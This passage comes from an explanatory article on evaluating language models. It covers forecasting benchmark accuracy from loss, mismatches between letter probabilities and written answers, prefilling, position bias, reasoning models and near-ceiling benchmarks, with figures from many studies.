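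Truong and colleagues fit these curves to the probability of the correct answer's text as well as to right-or-wrong responses. In simulations of the simplest version, in which every question has the same d, probabilities from two models were enough to estimate the difficulties almost perfectly, while right-or-wrong responses were needed from at least 64 models. The simulated probabilities contained little noise, though, so the advantage may be smaller with real data.

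The main test used 6,612 checkpoints from the DataDecide collection. The researchers used the models trained on five of the datasets to estimate the properties of all the questions. They then estimated the abilities of models trained on the other 20 datasets from only 50 questions per benchmark, and used the curves to predict which datasets would give the highest accuracy at 1 billion parameters.

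On MMLU and both parts of ARC, the method did about as well as the ordinary two-step forecast based on answer probabilities. It did better on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and Social IQa, but produced no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues attribute this to questions that are too similar in difficulty. The standard deviation of difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.29 on HellaSwag, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge.

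The reduction in questions is also somewhat smaller than the advertised 99.9%, which compares 50 questions with the full set of 37,682. Using 50 questions on each of ten tests requires 500 in total, a reduction of 98.7%. A team must also first collect other models' answers to every question.

The method can use ability measured on one test to predict results on another. Ability estimates from ARC Easy and ARC Challenge had a correlation of 0.99, and those from ARC Easy gave good forecasts for ARC Challenge. But if d is positive and ability rises with compute, every question's curve must rise too, so the formula can't represent the temporary declines on hard questions that Wu and Lo found. Those declines are among the cases where a forecast would be most useful.

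### How often the forecasts work

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, a review by Lourie, Hu and Cho, found no predictable scaling in most of its cases. That finding can be consistent with the successes above, because Bhagia and colleagues kept the architecture and data mixture fixed and left two noisy tests out of their main set. Even then, only four of their eight forecasts were within about 2 points for both models. A forecast is more likely to hold within one family of models on a large, low-noise test than across tests and training set-ups in general.

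Variation in a small model's loss can warn, before the large model is trained, that the prediction of its accuracy may be unreliable. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of the largest of their small models. Across ten tests, this variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in converting the 7-billion-parameter model's loss into accuracy. Ten tests is a small sample, but calculating the variation takes almost no compute.

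Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) found a similar mix of success and failure outside school-style exams. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, they examined whether larger models will better predict people's survey answers, their choices in psychological experiments and changes in their lives over decades. They fitted the first step to 85 models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations and used 35 open models with up to 70 billion parameters for the second.

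Loss fell steadily with compute in all three areas, and compute explained 85% to 97% of its variation. Predicting accuracy from loss was less reliable. Scale was not expected to help in at least a third of the 24 psychological experiments. In one of these, loss did not improve with compute, and in seven others, loss explained less than 30% of the variation in accuracy.

One of the more promising forecasts is for an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between options with uncertain rewards. The best model predicted 72% of their choices, with a loss of 0.7. Ziems and colleagues estimate that reaching 90% would require a loss of 0.2 and about 40 times more compute. They describe such figures as rough estimates of magnitude, and there is reason to think the figures are optimistic. In the paper's formula, the logarithm of the loss falls linearly with the logarithm of compute, so the loss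 never reaches zero. Yet the paper estimates that 83 times more compute would bring the loss on survey answers from Myanmar from 0.48 to nearly zero, because it subtracts 0.25 for every tenfold increase. If the slope of −0.25 belongs to the stated formula, that much compute would reduce the loss only to about 0.16.

The study's forecast of changes in people's lives gives a maximum accuracy of 77%, which comes from extending a straight line to zero loss. But if the loss is the negative log-probability of the true answer, zero loss means that the model gives every true answer a probability of 1, so its accuracy must be 100%. Bhagia and colleagues avoid this contradiction by adding an artificial data point with zero loss and 100% accuracy before fitting their sigmoid.

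### Why the results may not carry over to letters

DataDecide, the bits-per-byte comparisons and the item-response forecasts all score the text of answers, so their results don't transfer directly to the letter log-probability. For example, total probability over the answer options was a successful measure in DataDecide. A model that gives more probability to "iron", "basalt", "magma" and "quartz" has probably been trained on more text about rocks and metals, but one that gives more probability to "A", "B", "C" and "D" is only more likely to reply with a letter. Ranking datasets by small models' letter log-probability could therefore favour those that contain the most quizzes.

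Bhagia and colleagues tried to forecast MMLU accuracy when models answer with the letter of an option. Their small models hadn't learned to answer that way, so they used checkpoints of the large models instead. Letter accuracy in these runs was random at first, then rose rapidly on all the tests at almost the same time, and finally improved slowly. No single sigmoid could fit all three phases, so the researchers fitted one only to checkpoints from the last phase.

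The resulting forecasts were accurate, within 0.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.4 points for the larger one, but they required about half of the first model's training run and a quarter of the second's. The two models also needed separate curves, although a single curve had been enough for answer text. The forecasts still used the bits per byte of the answer's text as the loss. Once a model has learned the letter format, the likelihood of the answer's text can predict its accuracy when answering by letter, but a small model can't show when a larger one will learn the format.

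The experiments on human choices are the main example here of forecasts that use answer labels. Ziems and colleagues calculate the loss on the letters that stand for a participant's options, and find that it falls smoothly from 10¹⁸ operations, far below the roughly 10²² at which older models began to beat chance on MMLU when answering by letter. The task may be easier than MMLU in one respect, because the prompt includes the participant's earlier choices, which reveal the valid letters and the ones the participant tends to pick. A model could use these patterns to improve its predictions without connecting a letter to the content of an option, which MMLU requires. The study doesn't report the option mass separately, so it's unclear how much of the early improvement came from learning to produce a valid letter.

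## Chat and reasoning models: when the letter probability is not the answer

A chat model may begin its reply with "Sure" or "The answer is" instead of a letter. An evaluator can still compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D at that first position, but the most probable letter may differ from the answer the model goes on to write. The problem is greater for reasoning models, which write a long text before giving the letter.

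### Letters that differ from the written answer

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested six chat models on MMLU in *My Answer is C*. They told each model to reply with just one letter, presented every question ten times with the options in different orders, and used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in each reply. The Gemma result in the table comes from a follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the most probable letter differed from the written answer.

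| Chat model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy, most probable letter | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

Two methods can have similar accuracies and still disagree on many questions. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the two methods gave different answers on a tenth of the questions, but their accuracies differed by only 0.4 points because each method was right on some questions that the other got wrong.

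Refusals cause some of the mismatches. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, but the letter probabilities still produced a score for it. Others come from how a model starts its reply. Gemma usually began with "Answer:", and reading the letter probabilities a few tokens later helped only slightly. The prompt can also distort the probabilities. When Wang and colleagues showed Llama 2 70B a sample reply that read "Answer: C", C became the most probable letter on about 85% of a set of opinion questions, though the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

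These models are now old, and a more recent test found almost no mismatch. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 checkpoints from five lines of open models, from before chat training to final release. They began each reply for the model with "Answer:". In their main check, the written letter contradicted the most probable one in less than 1% of cases for every combination of model, prompt format and dataset. The main problem was that the base version of Mistral wrote no letter at all in up to a tenth of cases.

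The test design partly guarantees this agreement. The models always wrote their most probable next token, so if that token was a letter, the two answers could differ only if the model later changed its answer. The result therefore mainly shows that these models give a letter immediately after "Answer:". It doesn't show that they would choose the same option if they wrote an explanation first.

### Supplying the start of the reply

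Prefilling means writing the first words of a model's reply for it. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, tested prefilling with the phrase "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The next table gives their MMLU results without the phrase, then with it. The middle column shows how often an option label was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. The last column shows accuracy when the evaluator compares only the labels' probabilities.

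| Chat model | Label is the most probable token | Accuracy among labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% → 99.3% | 63.1% → 68.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% → 97.0% | 68.9% → 69.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% → 61.9% | 65.1% → 66.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% → 41.2% | 76.4% → 79.7% |

Without the phrase, Phi-4 would have begun its answer with something other than a label on almost nine questions in ten, but its most probable label was still correct 76.4% of the time. The relative probabilities of the letters can therefore be informative even when all of them are small. In such a case, the log-probability of the correct letter would be very low, and prefilling could raise it greatly without the model learning anything.

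For Gemma 2 9B, the relative probabilities of the labels were misleading too. The most probable label was correct 33.9% of the time without the prefilled phrase and 72.1% of the time with it. One possible reason for such errors is that a label can also be an ordinary word, as when "A" begins the sentence "A possible answer could be C". Cappelletti and colleagues found that asking the model to answer with only a label was less reliable than prefilling.

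Prefilling doesn't always work, as the Phi-4 result shows. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to name a number. Even with a prefilled reply, one version of Mistral 7B gave the valid numbers a total probability below 0.0001.

### Option mass as a warning sign

Checking whether the most probable token is a label gives only a yes or no for each question, whereas the option mass ranges from 0 to 1. Guo and colleagues measured the option mass by adding up the probabilities of the options' first tokens, as they would appear right after the prompt. They counted a first token shared by two options, such as a space, only once.

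They ran seven chat models on 64 prompts each from the test described earlier, in which a model forecasts how many readers will answer a quoted question correctly. In 434 of the 448 cases, the five permitted forecasts together received less than half the probability. When they prefilled the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", this happened in only 14. Failures should be less common on ordinary multiple-choice prompts, which contain no quoted question for the model to answer by mistake.

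Changing the prompt was less effective than prefilling. On Qwen3-4B, marking where the quoted question began and ended and asking the model not to answer it left the option mass below half in 43 of the 64 cases, compared with two after prefilling. Deleting the quoted question's instruction to answer with a letter raised the median option mass above 0.9998 on the three Qwen3 models, but the forecasts still ranked questions less well than those made after prefilling. A high option mass is therefore not enough to show that a score measures what the evaluator wants.

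Even after prefilling, the forecasts were weak. For the Qwen3 models, about 62% of the time a question the reader got right received a higher forecast than one the reader got wrong, compared with 49% before prefilling. The average squared error was still slightly worse than if every forecast had been 50%.

Guo and colleagues also found a failure with ordinary answer letters. They gave a model reading-comprehension questions and looked up the probability of each letter with a space in front of it, although the model was about to write the letter without one. On questions whose answer was in the text provided, the median option mass was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, compared with almost 1 for the correct tokens. Yet the top-scoring option was the same with either set of tokens on 96% of all the questions, and using the correct tokens only raised accuracy from 69.6% to 72.1%.

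The logarithm of 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ is about −31, so a misplaced space could lower the letter log-probability by about 31 nats and barely change accuracy. Accuracy is not always so stable, though. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examined the same choice of token and, according to Guo and colleagues, found that accuracy changed by up to 11% and some models changed places in the ranking.

### More confidence without more knowledge

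Chat training can also change the letter probabilities when the model answers in the right format. In tests by Yao and colleagues, it multiplied the typical log-probability gap between the top two letters by about 2 to 20, while accuracy on MMLU changed by only a few points. In the released models, the median option-restricted probability of the top letter was between 0.89 and 1.0, while MMLU accuracy was between 57% and 71%.

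Such a change can push the mean letter log-probability below that of uniform guessing even though the model chooses the same answers, as the earlier example of an overconfident model showed. A learning curve that continues from pre-training into chat training could therefore fall sharply without the model losing any knowledge.

### Letter and position bias

A finished model may favour an option because of its label or its place in the list. Evaluators can reduce this bias by asking the question with the options in several orders and averaging the results for each option's content.

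In the question about Earth's core, suppose a model's preference for the content of the options is 3 for iron and 1 each for basalt, magma and quartz. Without bias, iron's share would be 3/6 = 0.50. But the model also multiplies the weight of whichever option is labelled A by 4. Rotating the list puts each option at each letter once:

| Iron's letter | Iron's share | Share of the option at A | Model's choice |
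|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12/15 = 0.80 | 0.80 | iron |
| B | 3/9 = 0.33 | 0.44 | another option |
| C | 3/9 = 0.33 | 0.44 | another option |
| D | 3/9 = 0.33 | 0.44 | another option |

The model answers correctly in only one of the four orders, but the averaged probabilities give the right answer, with iron at 0.45 and each of the other options at 0.18. Averaging the logarithms of the shares, exponentiating, and rescaling the results to sum to one would recover the unbiased 0.50 exactly, because this bias multiplies the weights. Real biases may be less regular. Using all four orders takes four times as much computation, and it can't separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position, because A always labels the first option.

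Averaging can't fix letter probabilities that don't represent the model's answer. In *Look at the Text*, the written answers of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B depended less on option order than their letter probabilities did, even after the researchers corrected the probabilities with PriDe, a method that estimates and removes letter bias. Mistral 7B's most probable letter usually matched its written answer, and its written answers had no such advantage.

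Song and Park tested the effect of position on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. They described each question by the top option's probability and by how evenly the model divided the rest among the other options. When they always put the correct answer at A, or always at D, the average distance between questions on these two measures fell from 0.404 to 0.357 on ARC. On the other three benchmarks, no position changed this distance by more than 0.014. The overall spread of the probabilities was therefore stable, but individual answers may still have changed. The test rescales the probabilities of the four letters to sum to one, so it can't detect when the model gives those letters little total probability.

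### When several options are correct

An option's position can matter a great deal when the content of the options doesn't settle the choice. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested three commercial "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of a written reply: TypeSafe's Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. One question asked which passages help show whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older. The answer requires both players' birth dates, but Jev gave a probability of 0.93 to the passage about Rubin and 0.07 to the one about Sharapova.

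When a list had several correct options, the average gap between the most and least probable of them was 55 to 74 percentage points across three datasets. Some of these options may have been more relevant than others, so Munot also gave the models lists of five identical copies of a correct option. The average gap between the most and least probable copies was still 17 to 79 points. Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions chose the first copy in 76% to 98% of their answers.

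But when only one tool in the list was correct, moving it from first to tenth place changed the accuracy of Jev and Liquid d1 by at most 4 points. So a model can seem almost free of position bias on clear questions and still have a strong bias on ambiguous ones. If ordinary chat models behave similarly, a low log-probability for the official answer may mean only that another option is also defensible.

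### Reasoning before the answer

When a model reasons first, the probability of the letter depends on the reasoning already written. The chance that the model will answer correctly is an average over all the reasoning it might produce:

chance of a correct answer = sum over possible reasoning texts of P(reasoning | question) × P(correct letter | question, reasoning)

Suppose a model reaches the right conclusion in 70% of its attempts at a question and then gives the correct letter a probability of 0.99. In the other 30%, it reaches a wrong conclusion and gives the correct letter only 0.001. The probability measured in any single attempt is close to 1 or 0, while the model's overall chance of answering correctly is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.001 ≈ 0.69.

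Averaging log-probabilities over many attempts doesn't recover that chance either. The average is −2.08, whereas the logarithm of 0.69 is −0.37, because the failed attempts pull the average far down. Averaging plain probabilities does give 0.69, but when each reading is so close to 0 or 1, this is nearly the same as counting correct answers. With ten attempts, the standard error of the success rate on this question would be about 14 percentage points. One attempt per question can still estimate average accuracy well on a large benchmark, since luck on individual questions tends to cancel out.

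Reading the letter probability before the model has reasoned avoids the need for repeated attempts, but it measures how well the model answers without reasoning. The probability of the first token in a normal reply is no substitute, because it can have little to do with whether the answer will be right. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 on maths problems. When forced to begin with less likely tokens, down to the twentieth most likely, the model solved the problems about as often.

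The probability of the whole reply is more informative, though mainly for comparing different questions. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) compared the log-probability of complete responses with their correctness on six benchmarks. Chat-trained models usually did better on questions where their responses were more probable, especially in mathematics. But among several responses to the same question, the more probable ones were not consistently more accurate. Most of these tests had the models' extended "thinking" mode turned off, so they are only indirect evidence about reasoning models.

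### Access to token probabilities

Developers can read every probability from their own models, but outsiders often can't. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark based on fables, reports that OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o returned log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, which consistently included the answer labels. Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 didn't offer this. If the correct label isn't among the 20, an evaluator knows only that its probability is no higher than the twentieth token's, and can't calculate a mean log-probability.

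Some companies do sell access to answer probabilities, for example through the decision models that Munot tested in October 2026. These probabilities always sum to one over the options, so they can't be used to measure option mass. Jev and GPT-6 Luna Decisions also report only two decimal places. A very small probability can therefore appear as 0.00, which has no finite logarithm, and the smallest positive value, 0.01, has a logarithm of −4.6. The Brier score is better suited to probabilities of zero, as in the solar flare comparison.

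### Benchmarks near their ceiling

Strong models now score close to the maximum on many multiple-choice tests. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Gemini 3.8 Flash with thinking turned off scored 96.3% on the reading test RACE. On the questions such a model gets right, log-probability can still distinguish a narrow lead for the correct answer from a large one. This may help compare two versions of a model that have the same accuracy, provided they are equally well calibrated.

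Mistakes in the answer key limit this use. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, and two models choose the true answer to every question. The weaker model gives the official letter a probability of 0.98 on the correctly keyed questions and 0.001 on the faulty ones. The stronger model puts more probability on the true answers, so its figures for the official letter are 0.995 and 0.00001. Both models score 98% accuracy, but the stronger one has the worse mean log-probability, −0.24 against −0.16, because its losses on the faulty questions outweigh its gains on the rest.

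Finding and removing faulty questions would help more than changing the metric. Song and Park propose replacing the wrong options with unrelated city names, which should make the right answer obvious. If several models still get the question wrong, a person checks it. Some of these failures come from the replacement itself, so they don't prove that the original question is faulty.

Another approach is to make the same questions harder. An older method counts a four-option question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in all four rotations of the list, which lowers the score for random guessing from 1 in 4 to 1 in 256. Pooling the options of several questions widens the gap between strong and weak models. On RACE, Gemini 3.8 Flash led Qwen2.5-7B by 7 points in the ordinary format (96.3% to 89.5%) and by 29 points when the options of four questions were pooled (92.9% to 63.7%).
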